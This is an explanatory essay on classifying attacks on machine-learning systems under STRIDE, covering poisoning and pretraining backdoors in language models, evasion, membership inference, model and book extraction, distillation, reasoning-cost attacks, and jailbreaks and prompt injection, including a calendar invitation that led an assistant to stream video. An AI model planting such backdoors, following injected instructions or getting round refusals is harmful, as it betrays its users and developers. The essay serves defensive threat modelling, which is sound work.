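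An attacker can publish bad data without breaking into anything. In an example from Marshall and colleagues, someone submits an antivirus program as a malware sample, so that a detector trained on such submissions will flag the program and customers will stop using it. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment on a model that recommends warfarin (blood thinner) doses. The researchers added malicious records at a rate of 8 percent, which changed the dose by 75 percent for half of the patients. Siva Kumar and colleagues say such an attacker needs no special privileges.

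They still count the attack as a violation of integrity. That fits poorly with a definition based on who is authorized to make changes, since the developer collected the bad records and added them to the training set. Mauri and Damiani's definition has the same problem. A developer who trains on whatever the public posts has more or less invited strangers to contribute, which weakens the objection that nobody authorized them to add anything. Of the properties that Mauri and Damiani list for raw data, availability fits best, but only if the poison makes the model generally useless, because a model that works well except on a few inputs the attacker chose is still available.

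Access control does nothing against this attack, because the attacker never touches the company's systems. Marshall and colleagues suggest tracking where data came from, checking daily whether its distribution has shifted, and choosing learning algorithms that tolerate some bad records. They also suggest Reject on Negative Impact, which discards training examples that make the model less accurate. This should work against an attacker who wants to ruin the model, but not against a well-made backdoor, which doesn't reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

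If an outsider replaces a model in a public collection with a backdoored version, the attack is tampering, and a developer can detect it by checking the file against the publisher's signature. If the publisher planted the backdoor, the signature will be genuine. Nobody has impersonated the publisher, and no unauthorized party has changed anything, so neither spoofing nor tampering describes the attack well. Marshall and colleagues' comparison with a compromised certificate authority fits better, because the developer's mistake was to trust the source. They advise developers to train sensitive models in-house, or at least to vet whoever provides the data. They also say that a developer who discovers such a backdoor can no longer trust the model or any training data from that supplier.

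### How much poison a language model needs

Filtering public data would be less urgent if attackers had to supply a large share of it. Earlier experiments assumed a fixed share, such as 0.1 percent. At that share, an attacker would have to write 260 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read) for a model trained on 260 billion.

In October 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a test of that assumption, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest of these trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two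 smallest sizes, received about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each dataset and trained three models for each combination of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which rises as text becomes harder to predict, and treated a rise of more than 50 as success.

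With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035 percent of the training data for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016 percent for one with 13 billion. The attack's success therefore depended much more on the number of documents than on their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues found much the same pattern in two other settings. In one, they resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests only if they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the success of the fine-tuning attack.

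The study has important limits. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in pretraining, the first phase of training, survives the later training that normally teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They also found that more clean training slowly weakened the German backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that producing gibberish is much simpler than stealing data, and that the leading models are much larger than 13 billion parameters.

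*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the 2025 study, tested both persistence and a more harmful behavior. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data of three small models, then trained each one on clean data to act as an agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run the attacker's command. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of test prompts when the trigger was text that might occur naturally in a user's request. The figure was 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant in something the agent would read.

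Hu and colleagues then tested the rare trigger with fewer poisoned documents. With 2,500, the agent ran the command for 1.4 percent of prompts, a result from a single training run. These documents were shorter than those in the 2025 study and came to about 500,000 tokens, so the two attacks used similar amounts of text, yet the attack in the 2025 study reliably produced gibberish. The comparison isn't exact, because Hu and colleagues measured success after the extra training and Souly and colleagues measured it before, but it is a good reason not to quote 250 documents as enough for any backdoor. Hu and colleagues did not report how few documents the more effective trigger would need.

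*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned on 500 poisoned and 100,000 clean examples never responded to its trigger at two of the batch sizes tested (batch size is the number of examples a model learns from in one step). The effect of model size is unsettled. Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger in larger models, but Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, found the reverse after fine-tuning. They placed poison in public discussions to make models favor one answer over another. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent.

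An attacker who simply wants to make a model worse does seem to need a share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a fraction ε of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. They found that

Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*,

where *C* and *a* depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They did not test backdoors. Still, the contrast supports Marshall and colleagues' decision to separate targeted from indiscriminate poisoning, which a single entry for "poisoning" under tampering would hide. A developer may notice indiscriminate poisoning because the model performs badly. Hu and colleagues' poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones on standard tests (58.5 against 58.3 percent for the largest).

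Filters would therefore have to catch nearly every poisoned document, and many of Hu and colleagues' documents read like ordinary technical writing. They recommend paying attention to where data comes from, but think it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run, because the attacker's command has to appear in those actions whatever the trigger was.

### How a small change crosses a boundary

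A classifier divides all possible inputs into regions, one for each answer, separated by decision boundaries. Evasion pushes an input across one of these boundaries. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of attacks and defenses, describes the attacker as replacing an input *x* with *x* + δ. The attacker chooses δ, which can be no larger than a limit ε, to maximize the model's error.

Suppose a crude face recognition system looks at four pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1. It multiplies each brightness by a weight and adds up the results. A positive score means "employee" and a negative score means "stranger". A stranger attacking the system can change each pixel's brightness by at most 0.05.

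| Pixel | Weight | Original brightness | Contribution to score | Altered brightness | Contribution to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 4 | −2 | 0.70 | −1.40 | 0.65 | −1.30 |
| Total | | | −0.35 | | 0.05 |

The attacker brightens the pixels with positive weights and darkens the others. Every change pushes the score in the same direction, for a total of 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.4, which is just enough to cross the boundary. If the attacker had brightened or darkened each pixel by 0.05 at random, only one of the 16 possible combinations would have crossed it.

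The advantage of deliberate changes over random noise grows with the size of the picture. If a model's score is a sum of 10,000 pixels with weights of 1 or −1, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by 0.01 typically moves the score by about 1, because most of the changes cancel out and the total grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Changes whose signs match the weights all add up and move the score by 100. A model can therefore work well on grainy pictures and still fail when someone makes deliberate changes that a person would barely see.

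Real face recognition models are not linear, but many behave almost linearly over a small enough region. This near-linear behavior is only one proposed explanation for evasion. Halder and colleagues list others, including the shape of the decision boundary and the possibility that models rely on patterns that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb.

The attacker in the example knew the weights. According to Marshall and colleagues, an attacker without that knowledge can train a similar model, find input changes that fool it, and try them on the real one. They suggest a minimum time between queries to slow trial and error, but admit that the victim may see no suspicious traffic if the attacker probed offline.

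Poisoning can produce the same mistake by moving the boundary. If bad training data had raised the weight of the third pixel from 3 to 4.5, the original picture would have scored 0.10, and the stranger could have walked in without altering anything.

### Four categories for one attack

Each of the four categories that analysts have used for evasion describes something real about the example:

- It is tampering because the attacker changed the picture. Marshall and colleagues call evasion a breach of "model input integrity".
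- It is spoofing because the picture passes as a member of a class it doesn't belong to.
- It is elevation of privilege, on Marshall and colleagues' parallel, because the attacker chose the answer.
- It is denial of service, on their parallel for random misclassification, because the model gave a wrong answer.

Marshall and colleagues separate attackers who want a particular wrong answer from those who will accept any wrong answer. This distinction disappears when a model has only two possible answers, because only one of them is wrong. The important difference is then which mistake the model makes, even though the arithmetic is the same for both. If the model controls access, letting a stranger in resembles elevation of privilege, and keeping an employee out resembles denial of service.

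Evasion is harder for Mauri and Damiani, whose method depends on finding the property that a failure violates. Suppose someone with a valid account uploads an altered picture of their own to an image classifier, as the attacker does in the X-ray example. Authorization holds because the user may submit pictures and see the results. Integrity holds because no unauthorized third party has changed anything, and confidentiality holds because the model exposes only its input and output. Authenticity and non-repudiation also hold, because the model really did produce the answer and nobody can deny it.

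That leaves availability, which requires useful outputs that are clearly different from random noise. A confident wrong answer doesn't look like noise, but it isn't useful to the owner. Mauri and Damiani write that availability implies that "the learnt boundary is essentially correct". But the attacker's upload hasn't moved the boundary, and the model still answers nearly every other user correctly. If one misclassified picture is enough to show that the boundary is wrong, then this model, like most others, was unavailable before the attack.

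Mauri and Damiani also say that authenticity implies some confidence that predictions are valid. This could cover evasion, but it goes well beyond their definition, which requires only that the model generated the output. Under the definitions as written, the user has not violated anything.

A property of the model's behavior, rather than the sender's permissions, could fill the gap. For example, a model could count as robust at an input if no change smaller than ε alters its answer. This is easy to check for a linear classifier by dividing the score's distance from zero by the sum of the absolute values of the weights. In the example, this gives 0.35 ÷ 8, or about 0.044. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.05, so the model fails this test. Researchers have found ways to certify similar limits for some more complicated models.

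Such a property would also suggest a control. Duddu and colleagues describe adversarial training, in which developers train a model on altered inputs so that it learns to classify them correctly. This reduces the risk of evasion but can make membership inference easier, so a threat model should record the possible increase in the risk of information disclosure.

### Means, component or effect

Much of the disagreement is about whether an analyst should classify the attacker's means, the component they touched, or the effect. STRIDE's category names don't settle this, because "spoofing" and "tampering" describe what an attacker does, while "information disclosure" and "denial of service" describe the result. With ordinary software the choice often makes little difference. If someone edits a customer's record, for example, the means is tampering and the effect is a tampered record. In evasion,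 the means and the effect can fall under different categories.

An office door might have a camera and a face recognition model that unlocks it for employees. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention researchers who fooled face recognition with specially made eyewear. If a stranger wears such glasses and the model identifies them as an employee named Maria, the door opens.

| What the analyst classifies | Category | Control it suggests |
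|---|---|---|
| Means: the stranger poses as Maria | Spoofing | Ask for a badge or a PIN as well as a face |
| Component: the picture that reaches the model contains a misleading pattern | Tampering | Ask people to remove their glasses, and train the model on pictures with such patterns |
| Effect: a stranger is inside the building | Elevation of privilege | Let a face open only the lobby, and require separate permission for other rooms |

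All three controls are sensible, and none makes the others unnecessary. Requiring a badge doesn't help if the stranger has stolen Maria's. A model trained on patterned glasses may still fail against patterned makeup. Restricting a face match to the lobby limits the damage from any mistake by the model, including one nobody caused on purpose, but the stranger still gets into the lobby.

As on the X-ray upload site, protecting the picture in transit would help little, because the glasses were already there when the picture was taken.

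The category would change again if the effect were different. A stranger might shine a light at the camera so that the model stops recognizing employees. The stranger would still be interfering with the picture, but the effect would be denial of service, and the company would need another way to let people in.

A team that uses the category to choose a defense would do better to record the means, the component and the effect separately. It still has to ask which part of the system the attacker reached first. For example, the lock's supplier might have trained the model to open the door for anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses. At the door, this backdoor would look exactly like evasion, because in both cases a stranger puts on glasses and walks in. A badge reader would still help, but training the model on other patterned glasses might not remove the backdoor. The company using the lock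 would need to replace the model and reconsider its supplier.

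## Model inversion, extraction and resource exhaustion through permitted queries

Anyone with an account on a prediction service may send it queries and read the answers. With enough queries, they may be able to reconstruct training data, copy the model or run up a large bill. Analysts disagree less about how to classify these attacks than about how to classify evasion. Reconstructing data and copying a model look like information disclosure, and overloading a model looks like denial of service.

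The categories describe the results of these attacks well, but they don't help much in explaining how the attacks happen. Information disclosure usually means exposing information to someone with no right to see it, but a paying customer has a right to see every answer and works out the secret from many answers, none of which contains it. Denial of service doesn't depend on permission, but the term suggests crashes and floods of traffic, and here the service may handle every query normally and bill for it. In either case, an access check on each query would find nothing wrong.

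### Searching for a face

Marshall and colleagues describe model inversion as a search for the input that gives the model the highest confidence in a chosen answer. Suppose a face recognition service returns a confidence score for each employee. An attacker who wants to know what Maria looks like submits a plain gray picture and gets a score of 0.02 for "Maria". The attacker brightens a few pixels and tries again. If the score rises to 0.03, they keep the change, and if it falls, they undo it. After thousands of steps, the score may be close to 1 and the picture may resemble the photographs of Maria in the training set.

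Model inversion works best when all the examples under a label show the same person. For the label "cat", the attacker would at best get a blend of features that many cats share. The search can also end in a meaningless pattern that scores highly, for the same reason that evasion works.

Microsoft's current classification separates such attacks by what the attacker learns. In attribute inference, the attacker knows part of a record, such as a patient's age and hospital, and works out the rest. In training data reconstruction, they get an accurate copy of a whole record. In property inference, they learn something about the whole dataset, such as the share of patients with a particular disease.

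### Testing whether Anna was a patient

Membership inference works because a model tends to perform better on records it was trained on than on new ones. Duddu and colleagues trace this difference to overfitting and memorization. A model is especially likely to memorize unusual records.

Suppose an attacker knows Anna's symptoms and diagnosis, and wants to find out whether a clinic trained its model on her record. The attacker submits her symptoms, and the model returns the correct diagnosis with a confidence of 0.97. To interpret that number, the attacker trains a similar model on other data and compares its scores for records it has and hasn't seen:

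| Confidence in the correct diagnosis | 1,000 records in the training set | 1,000 records outside it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or more | 400 | 50 |
| Below 0.95 | 600 | 950 |

If the attacker labels a record as training data whenever its score is at least 0.95, they correctly identify 40 percent of the records in the training set (the true-positive rate) and wrongly flag 5 percent of the others (the false-positive rate).

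The test is mainly a danger to people the attacker already suspects are patients, because a "yes" is too unreliable to be much use in searching a whole town. If there was already an even chance that Anna was a patient, a "yes" is right 400 times out of 450, or 89 percent of the time. But if the attacker tests all 10,000 people in a town where 100 are patients, the test flags 40 patients and 495 other people, so only about 7 percent of its "yes" answers are right.

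The test needs only one query per person. The clinic could make the test harder by returning the diagnosis without a score. Bitton and colleagues distinguish access to scores from access to decisions alone, because an attacker who sees only decisions has less information. The attacker could still check whether the model gets Anna's diagnosis right, but that is usually a much weaker clue.

### What differential privacy limits

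The general definition of differential privacy, which Duddu and colleagues use, adds a second number, δ, to the inequality given earlier for ε alone. For any training sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *O* of possible results of the training procedure *M*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *O*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *O*] + δ.

The number δ allows for rare cases in which the limit set by ε fails, so developers keep it very small.

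The inequality leads directly to a limit on membership tests. Let *D* contain Anna's record and let *D′* contain somebody else's in its place. For some of the models that training might produce, the attacker's test says "yes". If *O* is the set of those models, then

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ,

where both rates are averages over possible training runs. If δ is practically zero, a test with rates of 40 and 5 percent is possible only if e^ε is at least 8, which makes ε at least 2.1. The table shows the best possible true-positive rate for a test that wrongly flags 5 percent of people:

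| ε | Highest possible true-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 13.6% |
| 2.1 | About 41% |
| 5 | 99.4% |

(The last figure comes from applying the same inequality to the "no" answers.) A developer who advertises differential privacy with an ε of 5 therefore promises very little protection against this test, although real attacks may be much less successful than the limit allows.

Differential privacy's limit holds however many queries the attacker sends, because it applies to the finished model. Rate limits and rounded scores can't offer that. But the limit applies to single records, so if Anna visited the clinic ten times and each visit produced a record, the ε that applies to her is ten times as large. Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model or learning what share of the patients have a disease. Developers usually achieve differential privacy by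 adding noise to the training updates, which tends to make the model less accurate.

### Microsoft's ruling on membership inference

In 2019, Marshall and colleagues left membership inference to Microsoft's privacy staff, calling it "a privacy issue, not a security issue". Duddu and colleagues also class it as a privacy risk, separate from evasion, poisoning and model theft. This makes some sense, because whether it matters that someone was in a dataset depends on the dataset, and privacy specialists are used to judging that.

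The case against the ruling is stronger. Anna's attendance at the clinic is itself confidential, and Marshall and colleagues mention researchers who inferred more than membership. The researchers predicted a patient's main procedure, such as an operation, from attributes like age, gender and hospital, and so learned a medical fact. The defenses also involve changing the training method and the service's answers, so the engineers have work to do whichever department is in charge.

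Microsoft's current classification treats membership inference as a security vulnerability only if an attacker can reach sufficient confidence or accuracy, but it gives no threshold. This seems better than the 2019 rule because it makes the answer depend on evidence. Under the current rule, the test on Anna might count as a vulnerability when the attacker already suspects her, but the search of the whole town probably would not.

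### Books in chatbots

Language models can sometimes repeat long passages of their training data word for word. Researchers also call this extraction, but it differs from model extraction because the attacker gets the data rather than the model.

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover thirteen books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening words of a book, asked it to continue the text exactly and, if that worked, kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied with the plain request. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a simple jailbreak that tries random variations of the request until one succeeds.

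They counted only nearly exact passages of at least 100 words in the right order. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

| Model | Share of the book recovered | Variations tried before one worked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 258 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | None needed |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | None needed |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 5,179 |

These are the most successful runs, with different settings for each model, so Ahmed and colleagues warn against using them to rank the models. They also chose mostly books that an open model had memorized heavily, according to an earlier study. Even so, most of their experiments recovered 10 percent of a book or less. All four models are now old, but the procedure still worked on some of the systems in December 2025, three months after the researchers told the companies about it.

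Keeping each answer short helped the researchers get past filters on the models' output. A filter that checks answers one at a time processes only about a page of text, even when a user is extracting a whole book over many queries.

Fine-tuning can also bring out memorized text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models to turn plot summaries back into the full text of copyrighted passages. The models then reproduced as much as 60 percent of other books by the same author that were not in the fine-tuning data. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) points out that researchers had already shown that fine-tuning could do this, and had used ChatGPT's public fine-tuning service to recover pieces of *New York Times* articles. Marshall and colleagues' design review includes the question of whether each way of interacting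 with a model could reveal its training data. For a language model, the answer should cover fine-tuning if customers can pay for it.

The experiments matter for information disclosure because a model could memorize a confidential document the same way it memorizes a bestseller, especially if the training data contained several copies. Microsoft's classification would rate the reconstruction of a bestseller as low severity because the text is public, and the lawsuits over these results are about copyright.

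### Solving for a linear model

A linear model, like the crude face recognition system described earlier, is the easiest kind to copy. Its score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant called the bias:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*

The model has *d* weights and one bias, so an attacker has *d* + 1 unknown numbers to find. If the service returns exact scores, each answer gives one equation, and *d* + 1 suitable queries are enough to solve for the weights and bias.

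The simplest method is to set all the inputs to zero, which returns the bias. The attacker then sets one input at a time to 1. The face recognition system had four pixels with weights of 2, −1, 3 and −2, and no bias. It falls to five pictures:

| Pixels | Score returned | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | *b* = 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | *w*₁ = 2 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | −1 | *w*₂ = −1 |
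| 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | *w*₃ = 3 |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | −2 | *w*₄ = −2 |

Marshall and colleagues advise services to answer only well-formed queries. A picture with a single bright pixel might fail such a check, but the attacker could instead send five ordinary photographs that look innocent, as long as none of the resulting equations follows from the others.

Many services return a probability *p* instead of a raw score. If the service uses the standard conversion, the attacker can recover the score as ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). A probability of 0.881 means a score of 2.0. If the service rounds the probability to 0.88, the attacker knows only that the score is between about 1.95 and 2.04. This makes the copy less accurate, but more queries can improve it. If the service returns only "employee" or "stranger", the attacker has to search for inputs where the answer changes. This takes more queries and reveals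 the weights only up to a common factor, but a copy with all its weights doubled would make the same decisions.

### Training a copy

Larger models rarely allow such a neat solution. The attacker instead collects many inputs, sends them to the model, records the outputs and trains a new model on the pairs. The copy learns to reproduce the original's outputs, at least on inputs like those the attacker collected. It doesn't need the same weights or even the same design. The attacker can use the copy to prepare evasion attacks offline or, as Marshall and colleagues note, invert it to recover training data.

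Mauri and Damiani define confidentiality as exposing "no information but the model's input and output". Someone who trains a copy of a model through permitted queries sees only inputs and outputs, so the original is still confidential under that definition. Mauri and Damiani's more formal definition doesn't rule out copying either, because it protects only the training records.

The definition could be repaired by limiting what someone can work out from the outputs. For instance, a model's function could count as confidential if, for anyone who sends at most *q* queries,

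agreement of their best copy with the model ≤ agreement they could reach without any queries + α.

The comparison is needed because a bad copy may often agree with the original. If 90 percent of the people at a door are strangers, a program that always answers "stranger" agrees with a good face recognition model about 90 percent of the time. Microsoft uses a similar comparison for training data, since its example of reconstruction is a copy that "would not have been possible without access to the model".

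The owner would have to choose *q* and α, and may discover in doing so that the goal is unachievable. The four-pixel system cannot meet the definition once *q* reaches five, unless its owner stops returning exact scores. A service that sells unlimited exact answers from a simple model is in effect selling the model. The owner should learn this during threat modeling, but would not learn it by using the original definition.

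### Distillation by competitors

Training a model on the outputs of a stronger one is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accused three Chinese AI companies of doing it to Claude without permission:

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading other models' answers |
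| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Use of tools, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |

According to Anthropic, the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says many of the prompts looked harmless individually. One resembled an ordinary request for careful data analysis, and became suspicious only because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

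The accounts belong under spoofing. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies needed other identities, which they got through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. The false accounts also helped the companies get around limits on individual customers. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. If each account were limited to one query per second, one account would need 185 days to collect them all, while 24,000 accounts would need about 11 minutes.

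Better identity checks would stop this use of false accounts but not distillation itself. A competitor with a genuine account could send the same prompts, and every query would pass the technical access check even if the terms of use forbade the purpose. A team that recorded only spoofing would miss this threat. If it recorded only information disclosure, it might rely on a limit for each account, which an attacker could evade by spreading queries across false accounts.

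Anthropic is hardly a neutral source, since it competes with the companies it accuses and uses the episode to argue for export controls on chips. But others have made the same accusation. Just Security, a law and policy journal, says OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named the three companies Anthropic accuses, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say the companies spread their requests over several providers so that no single provider would see the whole pattern. China has rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

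Tom's Hardware also reports that foreign developers have bought logs of other people's conversations with the models. No limit on queries would catch this, because the distiller sends none and the logged queries came from ordinary users with legitimate accounts.

These campaigns also show a weakness in the repaired definition of confidentiality. A distiller may not care whether the new model agrees with Claude, as long as it gets better at coding. The owner of a large language model would do better to measure how much the queries improve a competitor's model on commercially important tasks.

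### Making a model work harder

A short, valid query can keep a model's hardware busy for much longer than its length suggests. In 2020, researchers described sponge inputs, which an attacker designs to make a model use as much energy or time as possible. For example, a language model may read a common word as a single token but split a string of odd characters of the same length into several, which gives it more to process. Other inputs lead a model to produce an unusually long answer.

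Reasoning models made resource exhaustion easier because they write out intermediate steps, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. In OverThink, a 2025 attack, the attacker hides an irrelevant puzzle in a web page or document that the model will read. The model works through the puzzle and then answers the user's question correctly. The user may notice only a delay, and whoever pays for the tokens gets a larger bill. In later attacks, the attacker searches for wordings of the user's own prompt that make the reasoning longer.

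OverThink arrives as indirect prompt injection, but the damage comes from the amount of work. A simple calculation shows how large it can be. Suppose a shop's chatbot uses a model that costs $10 per million output tokens, including the reasoning, and answers 10,000 questions a day:

| | Ordinary question | Question with a hidden puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 500 | 20,000 |
| Cost of one answer | $0.005 | $0.20 |
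| Cost of 10,000 answers | $50 | $2,000 |
| Cost over 30 days | $1,500 | $60,000 |

If the shop rents computing power that scales with demand, the chatbot may stay fast, but the shop loses $58,500 in a month. If the shop runs the model on its own machine, the bill barely changes, but customers have to wait. A machine producing 2,000 tokens a second can answer four ordinary questions every second, but only one that contains a puzzle every ten seconds.

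STRIDE's denial of service category covers the slow chatbot but doesn't really cover the fast, expensive one, because that one stayed available to everybody throughout. The difference matters when the shop chooses a defense. A spending limit of $200 a day would stop the financial loss, but 1,000 questions with puzzles would use it up and take the chatbot offline for everyone until the next day, which might be what an attacker wanted.

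OWASP's 2025 list of risks for language model applications replaced an earlier entry on denial of service with "unbounded consumption". The new entry includes running up someone's costs, which OWASP calls "denial of wallet", and copying a model through its public interface. STRIDE would put the copying under information disclosure, but OWASP's grouping makes sense because both losses happen when nobody limits how much one person can take from the model.

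### Limits on totals

Threat models therefore need to account for how much someone can get from many permitted queries together. In a data-flow diagram, the team could label the arrow for incoming queries with the query limit, the period it covers, and whose queries count towards it. They could then ask what an attacker would learn, or what the team would pay, if someone reached that limit.

| Attack | STRIDE category | What a control on one query can do | Total to limit |
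|---|---|---|---|
| Model inversion | Information disclosure | Return less detail | Queries that search for the same answer |
| Membership inference | Information disclosure | Leave out the confidence score | How many people one attacker can test |
| Model extraction and distillation | Information disclosure, with spoofing if the accounts are false | Round the scores | Queries by everyone working together |
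| Resource exhaustion | Denial of service if users suffer; no clear category if only money is lost | Limit the length of the answer | Tokens and money, for each customer and for the whole service |

Controls on single queries still help because they lower the worst possible total. If an answer can have at most 20,000 tokens and an account can ask 100 questions a day, 1,000 accounts can use 2 billion tokens a day, which costs $20,000 at the chatbot's price. Lowering the maximum length to 2,000 tokens would reduce the cost to $2,000, though some honest customers would no longer get the long answers they need.

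Unlike the other attacks, membership inference may need only one query to test whether Anna's record was in the training data. An attacker could therefore still test her under a limit on total queries, even if the limit prevented a search of the whole town. To protect her, the clinic would have to return less information in each answer or train the model with differential privacy.

Deciding which queries to count together is also hard. Counting each account separately would have missed most of what Anthropic found, so a service needs to keep query logs and look for accounts that share payment methods, timing or similar prompts. Anthropic says it has built tools to detect such coordination, tightened the checks on some kinds of account and begun sharing technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers. The sharing matters because a distiller who spreads requests over five providers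 may stay under the limit at each of them.

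## Whether jailbreaks and prompt injection are elevation of privilege

Jailbreaks and prompt injection also arrive as permitted text, but a single message may be enough to cause harm. Some authors classify both attacks as elevation of privilege, STRIDE's last category. Others reply that a user who gets a chatbot to misbehave has gained no privilege.

Strictly speaking, elevation of privilege means gaining an ability that the system's rules deny. Microsoft's severity classification for Windows defines it for server software as the ability to run arbitrary code or "obtain more privilege than authorized". For software on a user's own computer, the definition replaces "authorized" with "intended". Microsoft may have meant nothing by the change, but it affects whether a jailbreak counts as elevation of privilege. A jailbroken chatbot does something its developer never intended, though it is much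 less clear that the user has gained something they weren't authorized to have.

### The confused deputy

An attacker can gain new abilities without gaining another account. Suppose a company's reporting program has permission to write to any folder because it files reports for every department. A clerk who can't access the payroll folder asks the program to save a report there under the payroll file's name. The operating system lets the program overwrite the file because the program has permission.

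Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone has tricked it into using its own authority for them. This is elevation of privilege in the strict sense, because the clerk destroyed a file they had no permission to change, even though their permissions stayed the same. The usual fix is to make the program check the clerk's permissions before it writes.

An AI assistant is in a similar position whenever it holds permissions that the author of some text it reads does not.

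### The case for yes

STRIDE-AI (2026) replaces elevation of privilege with "alignment bypass". Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz explain this in one line, saying that bypassing a model's safety guardrails "constitutes privilege escalation". Their reasoning is presumably that a refusal works as a permission rule. A developer decides what a model may produce for the public and trains it to refuse everything else, so a user who gets around a refusal obtains something the developer had denied them.

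Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that attacks on language models have grown into a kind of malware with seven stages. In their account, prompt injection is the initial access, and jailbreaking comes next, as privilege escalation. They liken jailbreaking to moving from an ordinary user account to an administrator's, because it "unlocks the full capability of the underlying model". Later stages include exploring the system, staying in it and spreading to other systems. The research paper of the same name (2026) analyzes 36 studies and incidents in these terms.

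The comparison with an administrator overstates what a jailbreak gains on a plain chatbot. Administrators can read other people's files and create accounts, and a jailbroken chatbot can't do either for its user. The comparison fits agents better, but even an agent's privilege may not come from the jailbreak. In one attack that Schneier and colleagues describe, researchers hid a prompt in the title of a calendar invitation, and the victim's Google Assistant later opened Zoom and streamed video of the victim. Someone who could only send invitations gained the use of a camera because the assistant had permission to open Zoom. The assistant's owner might well ask it to do that, and no developer would train it to refuse in general.

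### The case for no

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot that has no tools gains only text. Their account can do what it could do before, they can't see anybody else's conversations, and nothing on the company's servers has changed, so their privileges haven't been elevated. The same is true under Mauri and Damiani's definition of authorization, which covers only whether the user was entitled to send inputs and receive outputs.

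The text a jailbreak produces may still be dangerous. Microsoft's list of content-related issues includes the disclosure of information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that the public can't readily find. A jailbreak that produced such information could do more harm than most elevations of privilege, but the harm would fall on people outside the system, and the attacker would not have crossed any boundary inside it.

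The argument against calling a jailbreak elevation of privilege is weaker when a developer allows some users to do more than others. If a company let vetted biologists use a model with some of its refusals removed, a member of the public who jailbroke the model would gain access the company had reserved for the biologists. That is quite close to the ordinary meaning of elevation of privilege.

### Rating by consequence

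Microsoft's bug bar for AI rates what the attacker achieves, as it does for evasion, so the rating doesn't depend on whether the attack counts as elevation of privilege. An injection that exposes another user's data or performs privileged actions on that user's behalf is critical if the victim doesn't have to do anything, and important if they have to click on something. Microsoft gives content-related issues no severity rating and decides only whether to investigate them.

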